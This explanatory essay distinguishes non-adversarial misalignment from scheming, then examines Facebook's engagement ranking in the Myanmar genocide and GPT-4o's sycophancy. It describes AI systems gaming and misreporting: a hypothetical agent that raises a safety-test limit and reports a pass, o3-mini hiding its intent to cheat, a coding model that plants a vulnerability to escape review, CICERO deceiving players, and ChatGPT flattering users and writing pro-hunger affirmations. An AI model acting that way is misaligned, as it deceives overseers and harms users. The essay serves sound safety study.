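# Non-adversarial misalignment: how AI systems that are not scheming can cause severe harm

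## What non-adversarial misalignment is and how it differs from scheming

An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users intend. The misalignment is non-adversarial when the system is not pursuing a hidden goal against those people. Examples include a chatbot that flatters its user at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy, and a programming assistant that deletes a failing test because a user asked it to make all the tests pass. A scheming system, by contrast, pretends to be aligned to gain or keep the power to pursue a different, longer-term goal. Scheming is central to many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, but a system with no such goal can also do great damage if it controls something important and fails in an ordinary way.

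Carter Musheno places departures from intent on a spectrum in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. At one end are trivial mistakes, such as a chatbot advising someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. Further along are models that exploit a loophole or conceal information because doing so advances an assigned or learned objective. At the far end would be a model with a durable objective incompatible with human control. No study has demonstrated this in a deployed frontier system.

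### How training can miss what its makers want

A language model is a large neural network that produces text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of writing. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The resulting network can imitate most of what people write, including their overconfidence and cheating.

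Post-training comes next. The model attempts tasks, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward, from a human rater, a second model that imitates such raters, or a program that checks, for example, whether a piece of code runs. The algorithm then adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring behaviour more common, a method known as reinforcement learning. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training.

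Developers choose a model's training examples and rewards, but they don't write its goals in code, so they have to find out afterward what goals it has learned. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built" (quoted by CSIS).

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it act in a loop. It issues a command, such as editing a file, running a program or sending an email, then reads the result and issues the next command, sometimes for hours without a person watching. An agent's bad command can take effect immediately, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it.

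*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking on such failures, traces misalignment to two sources. One is specification gaming, in which the reward is faulty and the model does whatever earns reward. The standard example is a system that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. According to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, the system found that it could collect more points by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. Points were a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the developers wanted. Reward hacking is the usual name for scoring well on such a measure without doing what it was meant to measure.

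The other source is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is right on every training example but more than one goal would have earned it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a toy example in which a trainer rewards a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects in the training environment. The model may learn to collect coins or to collect gold things in general, and it would score the same in training either way. In a new environment where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than coins, a model that had learned to collect gold things would go for the cupcakes, while one that had learned to collect coins would still go for the coins.

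None of this implies that a model wants reward. Carlsmith stresses that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely and leaves open what objectives, if any, form inside the model. So "the model hacked its reward" describes behaviour that several quite different internal states could produce, which is the main reason scheming is hard to tell from lesser failures.

### Bounded misalignment

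Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, calls the lesser failures "bounded misalignment" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). In bounded misalignment, a model fails to do what someone meant when they gave it a task X, but the failure is still related to X. The model does not pretend to work on X while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal Z of its own.

Barak describes two typical forms of non-adversarial misalignment. A model may complete a narrow reading of the task, following the letter of the instructions but not their spirit. Or it may be so eager to finish the task that it breaks constraints any user would have taken for granted. The second form is recklessness when it carries a risk of harm. Barak also lists other faults in current models, including dishonesty, hallucination (stating falsehoods by accident), disobedience and laziness, but he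 claims that these are not part of a secret project. If so, he argues, developers could use AI systems to monitor one another without fearing that all of them would collude.

In a note to the essay, he says that he is neither defining the term precisely nor justifying the claim that bounded misalignment dominates in current models, and that this may change as models become more capable. But he thinks careful monitoring during and after training would reveal such a change.

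Barak does not rule out that scheming might emerge as models become more capable. But he notes that current models are already very capable, citing one from OpenAI that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with a summarised chain of reasoning that ran to 125 pages. If long-term planning were enough to produce scheming, one might expect to have seen it by now. This is only weak evidence, because current models may already scheme too well for anyone to notice. Barak addresses this objection separately, granting that tests for scheming are hard and will get harder. He recommends monitoring models by several methods throughout training, so that developers are more likely to catch scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it. This recommendation is for future models and doesn't settle whether current ones already scheme.

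The word "related" is also ambiguous. A model might do whatever will get the best grade on every task it receives. Each failure would be related to its task, but together the failures would serve an aim that nobody assigned and that the model carries from task to task. Barak's informal wording doesn't settle whether such misalignment is bounded, and older attempts to draw the line classify the model in different ways.

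### Older distinctions, and where they disagree

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two kinds of failure by whether the system stays competent. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly in a novel situation it can't handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it, but its behaviour does not systematically work against human values. In a malign failure, the system stays competent and applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. Christiano allowed that even benign failures could threaten human existence in a high-stakes setting, as human incompetence could.

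He also gave a case that blurs his own distinction. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly off, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error, so an honest mistake about the person's preferences leads the system to optimise competently against them.

Carlsmith sorts models by their goals. His categories depend on the idea of an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes a model to do well. He explains most of the categories by analogy with an engineer whose employer wants good widgets and holds performance reviews.

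- A training saint pursues the thing the reward process rewards. This is the engineer who simply tries to make the widgets the company asked for.
- A misgeneralized non-training-gamer pursues something else that happened to score well in training, like an engineer with a slightly different widget in mind whose designs still get good reviews.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker cares about the score itself. The engineer wants the good review, and widgets are a means to it.
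- A schemer seeks a high score because this will bring power later, to itself or to other AI systems. Here the analogy gets stranger. The employer has wired the engineer's brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it towards better widget-making, and the engineer, who wants to compose music, makes excellent widgets so that the machine will leave that wish alone.

Any of these can be dangerous. Even a training saint will do the wrong thing if the developers rewarded the wrong thing. Carlsmith regards schemers as the most dangerous class, but not the only deceptive one. He separates lying in general from lying about one's own alignment, and both from scheming. CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, promised England its support in the North Sea and then told Germany to move in, all to win the game. A reward-on-the-episode seeker will likewise profess good intentions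 if raters give higher scores to models that do. A model that deceives users is a schemer only if the deception is part of a plan for power beyond the task.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw yet another distinction, based on whether the AI system knows it will cause harm. They divide the risks of AI into four areas: misuse, structural risks, mistakes and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a user asks for. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. An AI system makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because nobody has told it that the line needs maintenance. A system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend.

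Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusual sense. They count a system as knowing something if the reason for its harmful output is intrinsic, meaning that it lies within the model or its training, whether or not the model could put it into words. For instance, a reason is intrinsic if researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. Their example is a system that tells a joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

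These schemes classify the same behaviour differently. For example, a model might praise a weak argument because the user has said they like it. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment, since the user's stated opinion is an intrinsic reason that no designer would endorse. It is bounded under Barak's definition, because the praise still responds to the request for comment. Under Christiano's definition, it looks malign if the model is competently pursuing approval, and closer to benign if the model has only learned a crude habit of agreeing. Under Carlsmith's scheme, it could come from a misgeneralized model or a reward seeker, and we can't tell which from the praise alone.

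The DeepMind scheme is also inconsistent about whether a misaligned AI is an adversary. Its summary diagram gives the key driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", but the examples in the text include a lending system with a statistical bias against minority applicants, which is not an adversary in any ordinary sense. Non-adversarial misalignment is roughly the part of DeepMind's "misalignment" that the diagram's label doesn't fit. It includes failures on both sides of Christiano's line, and three of Carlsmith's four classes can produce it.

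Plain capability errors are best kept separate from misalignment, even though Barak's list of faults includes some. More skill or better information fixes a capability error, but neither will reliably fix a model that has learned to aim at the wrong thing, and more skill may make such a model worse.

### One false report, three explanations

Suppose a chemical company uses an AI agent to maintain the software behind an emergency relief valve. An engineer asks the agent to make a change, run the safety test and report back. The test simulates a sudden rise in pressure forty times, and the valve must open within two seconds each time. In three runs it takes nine seconds, but the agent reports that the test passed.

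The false report may have been a capability error. Perhaps the agent's file-reading tool cut the log off before the three slow runs. The agent then reported accurately on what it had, and DeepMind would call this a mistake. Or perhaps the whole log arrived and the model lost track of the numbers in a long file. That is also a capability error, provided nothing inside the model represented the failures. If a probe could read "failed" from the model's internal activity as it wrote "passed", DeepMind's definition would arguably classify the same report as misalignment.

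In a case of non-adversarial misalignment, the agent detects the three failures and tries two repairs, neither of which works. It then changes the test's limit to ten seconds, reruns it and reports that everything passed. During training, reports of finished work had scored better than admissions of failure, and graders seldom opened the test files. The agent has deceived the engineer, and quite possibly had full information about the valve when it did so, but nothing it did suggests a goal beyond making the task look complete.

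In the scheming version, the agent expects that an honest report would lead the engineers to review its work and then withdraw its access to the plant's network. It wants that access for something it plans to do months later, so it lies to protect its record. Most of the time, though, a schemer would protect its record by reporting accurately. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might avoid visible misbehaviour until they were very confident of escaping detection. A clumsy lie that any colleague could expose by opening the test file is therefore weak evidence against scheming.

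An investigator has several ways to separate these explanations, and the results one would expect are roughly these.

| Check | Capability error | Non-adversarial misalignment | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the complete log and run the agent again | Report becomes correct, if missing information was the cause | False reports continue | False reports may continue |
| Compare errors over many runs | Some real passes come out as failures | Nearly all errors favour "passed" | Errors favour whatever serves the later goal |
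| Reward admissions of failure, and make the agent aware of it | Little change | A reward seeker turns honest; a fixed habit may persist | Hard to predict; the agent may behave well for as long as the test lasts |
| Examine the defect in the software | No particular pattern | Leftovers of unfinished work | Possibly something useful later, such as a hidden way in |

The third check adapts what Carlsmith, following the analyst Holden Karnofsky, calls an honest test. The investigator arranges the model's real options, without tricking it, so that showing its true goals is its best move. This works well on a reward seeker, because the investigator knows what to offer. It works much less well on a schemer, whose goal is unknown and which may judge that waiting will serve that goal better than anything the investigator can offer. The test is therefore informative when a model changes its behaviour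 with the reward, but much less so when the model passes.

Carlsmith offers a parallel to the check on the defect, comparing software polished to impress a non-technical supervisor with software designed to embezzle from the company. A weak supervisor could miss the problem in either, but an expert who examined the code afterwards could often tell which it was.

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this can also help show whether a model was scheming. A remark like "the limit is too strict, I'll raise it so the task counts as done" strongly supports the non-adversarial explanation. Reasoning that mentions no bad intent is weaker evidence, because the model may have left it out. Transformer reports on an OpenAI study in which researchers penalised the model o3-mini for expressing an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. CSIS warns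 that future models may learn to omit or disguise their reasoning more generally.

An investigator who runs all of these checks can often establish that a failure was a capability error, and can sometimes make a good case that it was non-adversarial misalignment. Ruling out scheming is harder, because a capable schemer would try to produce the same evidence as a system that isn't scheming.

The boundaries between the classes are also blurry. Carlsmith expects that real models may have mixed motives, and he would ask whether such a model is enough of a schemer to be dangerous in the way schemers are. A model that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to plan beyond that task, but if the task lasts a year, the model may plan for the whole year to protect its score, which may closely resemble scheming.

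Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding model that moves from non-adversarial misalignment to scheming. Developers reward it according to how many of its proposed changes go into use. They want it to learn to write good code, but it learns to get changes accepted, so it writes mediocre tests and takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Up to this point it resembles the valve agent that edited its own test. As trust grows, the developers give it more permissions and less oversight, and it begins working against them by slipping in a vulnerability that will let it deploy code later without review. Its goal has not changed, but the new permissions gave it other ways to achieve that goal. As of April 2025, the DeepMind team had seen examples of goal misgeneralization, but none that had produced a long-term goal.

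### Severe harm and critical deployment

Severe harm here means deaths, large and lasting damage to institutions or infrastructure, or loss of human control over important decisions. Shah and colleagues use a higher threshold, reserving the phrase for incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A critical deployment is a use of AI in which one wrong action, or many similar ones, can do severe harm before anyone can undo it. In the relief valve case, one action is enough. An adviser that gives the same bad advice to millions of people may also be a critical deployment, even if no single answer does much harm. Barak says that bounded misalignment may lead to extremely harmful outcomes as the stakes of deployment rise, and his examples of such settings include the use of AI to develop further AI.

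Shah and colleagues at DeepMind think it relatively implausible that a mistake by itself would cause what they count as severe harm. They expect existing defences against attackers to stop accidents too, and in fields such as heavy industry, where accidents are the main worry, safety engineering already keeps the worst outcomes rare. They make two exceptions. An AI system that does original science might develop a harmful technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy AI despite the risks.

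The argument is reasonable, but it depends on people continuing to apply those precautions to AI systems and on the precautions continuing to work. It also covers only mistakes in DeepMind's sense, where nothing in the system's training pushes it towards the harmful output, so it doesn't cover the agent that edited its own test. The company had followed good engineering practice and required a safety test before installing the update, but the agent's training had given it a reason to make that test pass.

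## Facebook's ranking system and the violence in Myanmar

The relief valve agent could have caused a disaster with one false report. A system that ranks social media posts instead makes billions of small decisions, each affecting only what one person sees next. Facebook's is the main example of a deployed machine-learning system that optimized a proxy objective and that investigators have linked to mass killing.

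In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead. The court also found that the operations had destroyed all or part of about 392 villages.

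### How engagement ranking works

Facebook users usually have far more new posts waiting from friends, groups and pages than they will ever read. The ranking system determines which appear first, roughly as follows.

1. It gathers the posts that the person could see.
2. For each post, models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this person is to click on it, comment on it or share it.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results to get a score.
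4. It sorts the posts by score, highest first.

Suppose a platform gives a click 1 point, a comment 10 and a share 20. A newspaper reports that police looked into a rumoured attack on a pagoda and found nothing. A user posts that Muslims are coming to burn the pagoda down tonight. The platform's predictions for one reader, invented for this example, are as follows:

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
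|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | 12% | 1% | 1% | 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.42 |
| Hateful rumour | 8% | 4% | 3% | 0.08 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.08 |

The rumour ranks first, even though the reader is more likely to click on the report. A comment saying that the rumour is false would add as much to its score as an approving one. If only clicks counted, the report would rank first, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights.

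A platform can also correct the score. If a second model flagged the rumour as probable hate speech and the platform cut its score by 70%, the rumour would fall to 0.32 and the report would come first. This only works if the second model can detect hate speech in the language of the post.

Facebook kept its real weights secret, but in 2021 the Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents that gave some of the weights in a formula introduced in January 2018. A like was worth one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment thirty. These weights came too late to affect the killings of 2017, but Facebook had already ranked posts by expected engagement for years. A lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, discussed below, concerns algorithms that date from 2009, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

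Ranking can also change what people write. Someone who runs a page can see which posts reach a large audience and produce more like them, so a formula that favours outrage may lead people to post more of it, as well as making it more prominent.

This kind of system is too simple to scheme, because it only predicts reactions and sorts by the result, with no later goal to protect. It is less obvious whether the system is misaligned, since if Facebook wanted engagement and the system delivered it, the system did what its developers intended. The refugees who sued the company allege something similar. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, they say that Meta, Facebook's parent company, adjusted its algorithms to "boost" negative content because this increased engagement and advertising revenue. On their account, the system departed from what its users wanted, and the developers were at fault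 for choosing engagement as the proxy. A similar gap between what people approve of and what benefits them can make a chatbot sycophantic, and it could in principle affect whole economies steered by measurable proxies.

### What the investigators found

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the United Nations fact-finding mission investigating the violence, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). The mission was more cautious in its written report. It called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where Facebook is the internet for most users (quoted in Opinio Juris, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, 2018). The mission did not try to measure how much violence had resulted from social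 media, and asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy that advises companies on human rights, to assess its role in Myanmar from May to September 2018. BSR kept editorial control. Its *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) stressed the conditions around the platform: a minority of users who set out to incite violence, a population still learning to judge what it read online, and weak rule of law. These conditions were real, but an account that starts from abusive users treats the platform mainly as something they misused and gives less attention to how Facebook chose what to show everyone else. News outlets took the assessment as an admission of guilt, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) disputes that reading and calls the report "anodyne".

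Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went much further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had ignored repeated warnings. Part of its evidence came from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one, from August 2019, a Facebook employee wrote that there was compelling evidence that the company's "core product mechanics", including optimising for engagement, were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on the platform. However, the employee was writing about Facebook worldwide, two years after the massacres, so the document is stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for any particular claim about Rakhine State.

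### What Meta concedes, and the lawsuits

When Facebook published BSR's assessment, its product policy manager Alex Warofka agreed that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence (Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*). He was conceding a failure of moderation, which fits the position that PBS News described in *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), that Facebook was a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that failed to remove their posts. Meta has not conceded Amnesty International's central charge, that the platform wasn't neutral because its ranking system promoted the posts. Amnesty also criticises the company for providing no effective remedy to the Rohingya, including its refusal to fund education for refugees in Bangladesh.

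The main American lawsuit began in 2021, when a Rohingya refugee sued Meta in California on behalf of herself and others. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*, she had fled Myanmar after the army detained her father in 2012. A second refugee later joined the suit, and their claims included product liability and negligence. Goldman (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the attacks at issue took place at the start of the 2010s. A ruling on the facts would therefore have concerned violence that came before the 2017 operations.

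No court has ruled that Facebook's algorithm contributed to the violence. The trial court dismissed the case, and on April 28, 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026). The panel relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also rejected the plaintiffs' attempt to avoid Section 230 by arguing that the law of Myanmar should apply. The plaintiffs then asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, which Meta opposed in June 2026. Unless they succeed there or in the Supreme Court, the case will end without any finding on whether the algorithm contributed to the violence.

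The International Court of Justice couldn't decide Meta's liability either, because it hears only disputes between states and Meta was not a party, as Solomon (2026) points out in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* But the judges examined how the army had used Facebook, and their findings help separate the possible causes.

### Propaganda, moderation and ranking

The army and people linked to it ran a network of 43 Facebook pages. The commander-in-chief's office had a page with about 2.9 million followers. According to Solomon's account of the judgment, 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech between July and December 2017, or over 50 a day. CCDCOE's *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)* reports that military intelligence also used Facebook to warn both Buddhists and Muslims that the other group was about to attack.

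The court treated this campaign as part of the evidence that Myanmar intended genocide, and found that the campaign had helped create an atmosphere conducive to the violence. It rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. The judges accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but were not satisfied that they directly called for genocide or that the people who made them had the specific intent to destroy the group.

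Much of this propaganda would have reached people without any ranking system. A page with 2.9 million followers has a large audience even in a feed sorted by time, where posting often also brings more exposure. Ranking could have spread the propaganda to more people who didn't follow the pages and made it more prominent in the feeds of those who did.

Facebook also had too few moderators for Myanmar, a failure separate from its ranking system. In mid-2014, it had one Burmese-speaking moderator assigned to the country, working from Dublin. Amnesty International reports that the company has never disclosed how many it employed during the 2017 atrocities, though it said that it had hired dozens more in mid-2018. In 2018, a Reuters investigation found more than 1,000 examples of hate speech on the site, including posts that called Rohingya and other Muslims dogs and maggots (Taipei Times (2021)).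 With enough moderators, Facebook could have deleted many of these posts regardless of how its feed ranked them.

Weak moderation and engagement ranking each make the other more harmful. If moderators quickly remove hateful posts, a ranking system that favours them has few to promote. If the feed is sorted by time, a hateful post that nobody removes soon sinks below newer ones. But when moderation is weak and the feed is ranked by engagement, the post can stay up and keep collecting comments, which may raise its score further. It is therefore hard to assign each cause a fixed share of the blame, since removing either one might have prevented some of the same harm.

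To establish that ranking contributed to the killings, an investigator would need to show that many people saw hateful posts because the system promoted them, and that seeing those posts changed what people did. Meta holds the records that could establish the first point, and follower counts are a poor substitute. The second is harder to establish because soldiers did much of the killing as part of an organised operation, and the army had driven large numbers of Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed.

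The most plausible effect of ranking was on civilians. Some joined the attacks alongside the army, and the court held that Myanmar, by doing nothing to restrain them, had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Ranking may also have made the operations politically easier by deepening hostility toward the Rohingya among the Buddhist majority. The crackdown caused little outcry among this majority, but many of them already regarded the Rohingya as illegal immigrants, and that prejudice was much older than ranked feeds.

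### Experiments on ranked feeds

Nobody can rerun 2017 with a different feed. Researchers have, however, tested parts of the mechanism on American users of Twitter, now X.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied what engagement ranking promotes and whether users want it. In February 2023, they recruited about 800 Twitter users. For each person, they collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked and posts that a chronological feed would have shown at the same moment, then asked the person about both. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of those from the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%.

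Participants said that the political posts the algorithm picked made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the political posts in the chronological feed. Overall, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what people said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side.

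These results support the claim that engagement ranking departs from what users want, at least on politics, but the differences are fairly modest. More than half of the political posts were angry even without the algorithm's ranking.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) tested whether such posts change attitudes. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each post for eight signs of hostility to political opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, while control groups saw no such change. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer hostile posts then rated their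 feelings toward the opposing party about two points warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated them about two points colder. The paper compares this with roughly three years of ordinary change in American attitudes.

The largest earlier experiments had found much smaller effects. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) notes that researchers disagree about how social media affects polarisation. In 2023, academics working with Meta published several studies of the 2020 US election. One enrolled more than 23,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users, and switched some of them to a feed sorted by time for three months. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably differ from those of users who kept the ordinary feed. Another study cut how much people saw from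 like-minded sources by about a third, also with no measurable effect on attitudes. One that removed reshared posts had much the same result.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Sorting a feed by time changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts. On Facebook, sorting by time reduced uncivil content but increased political content and material from untrustworthy sources, and these effects may have offset one another. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the ordinary algorithm in the Facebook comparison may have been milder than usual.

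Both sets of results are hard to apply to Myanmar. A two-point change in feeling on a survey scale is small, and none of these studies measured violence. They also altered the feeds of scattered individuals, whereas Facebook ranked posts for nearly everyone online in Myanmar, so a person who saw a rumour there might have had neighbours who saw it too. The effects could have been larger in a country with few other sources of news, or smaller among people whose views of the Rohingya were already fixed. The experiments make it likely that engagement ranking gave hateful posts a wider audience in Myanmar, and plausible that this hardened some people's attitudes, but they can't show that fewer people would have died if Facebook had sorted its feed by time.

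## GPT-4o's sycophancy and harm to users

GPT-4o's sycophancy was more clearly unintended than the behavior of Facebook's ranking system, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

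OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems, reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an exchange from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations in praise of hunger, and it wrote them.

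### How approval entered the reward

OpenAI builds each update by training a base model on examples of ideal answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The reward combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the trained model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of a user's earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers to better ones. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

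Suppose, in an example where all the numbers are invented, that a user plans to quit work and spend $30,000 in savings on an app to predict lottery numbers. A candid answer explains that the draws are random, so the app can't work, while a flattering one calls the idea visionary. The main signals score each answer for accuracy and helpfulness, and an approval signal gives the chance of a thumbs-up.

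| Answer | Main score | Approval score | Reward with no approval signal | Reward with 20% approval | Reward with 40% approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once approval makes up more than 37.5% of the total, even though its main score is much worse. Training then makes flattering answers more common, including on other subjects.

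OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The example also shows how this could happen. If two teams each added a signal that favoured agreeable answers, and each signal took 20% of the weight, the candid answer would stay ahead with either signal alone but fall behind the flattering one with both.

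The shorter post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The user with the lottery app might press thumbs-up today and lose their savings six months later, but the feedback data would include only the thumbs-up. This explanation is plausible, but neither post-mortem reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs data, so it's unclear how much of the flattery that data caused.

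### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes questions. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one.

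The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. It released the model on the strength of the test results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

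The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of good advice would do well on it. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on a similar proxy, and OpenAI overruled them.

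OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

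The problem remained after the rollback. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the update made things much worse, but that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while. The lawsuits that followed mostly concern GPT-4o over a longer period than the few days in April when the update was live.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The best-known case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself on April 11, 2025. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that his family alleges ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused his death. The update was released two weeks after Raine died, so it can't have contributed to his death, although an earlier version of GPT-4o might have.

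More suits followed that November. In one, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, as described in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve cases, including Raine's and Shamblin's, under one court. OpenAI supported the grouping and Raine's father opposed it, as noted in the ruling, Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). By December 2026, 33 cases had been coordinated, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

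Charbel Habib, one of the newer plaintiffs, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had led his son Mathias, who died at 15, to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite some models' sycophancy as evidence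 that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

That last allegation conflicts with OpenAI's account that the flattery was a mistake. If the states are right, GPT-4o served its developer's commercial aims at its users' expense, as Facebook's feed did. For the April update, the post-mortems support OpenAI's account, since the company withdrew a version that users in its own test had liked. They provide less evidence about why milder sycophancy lasted so much longer.

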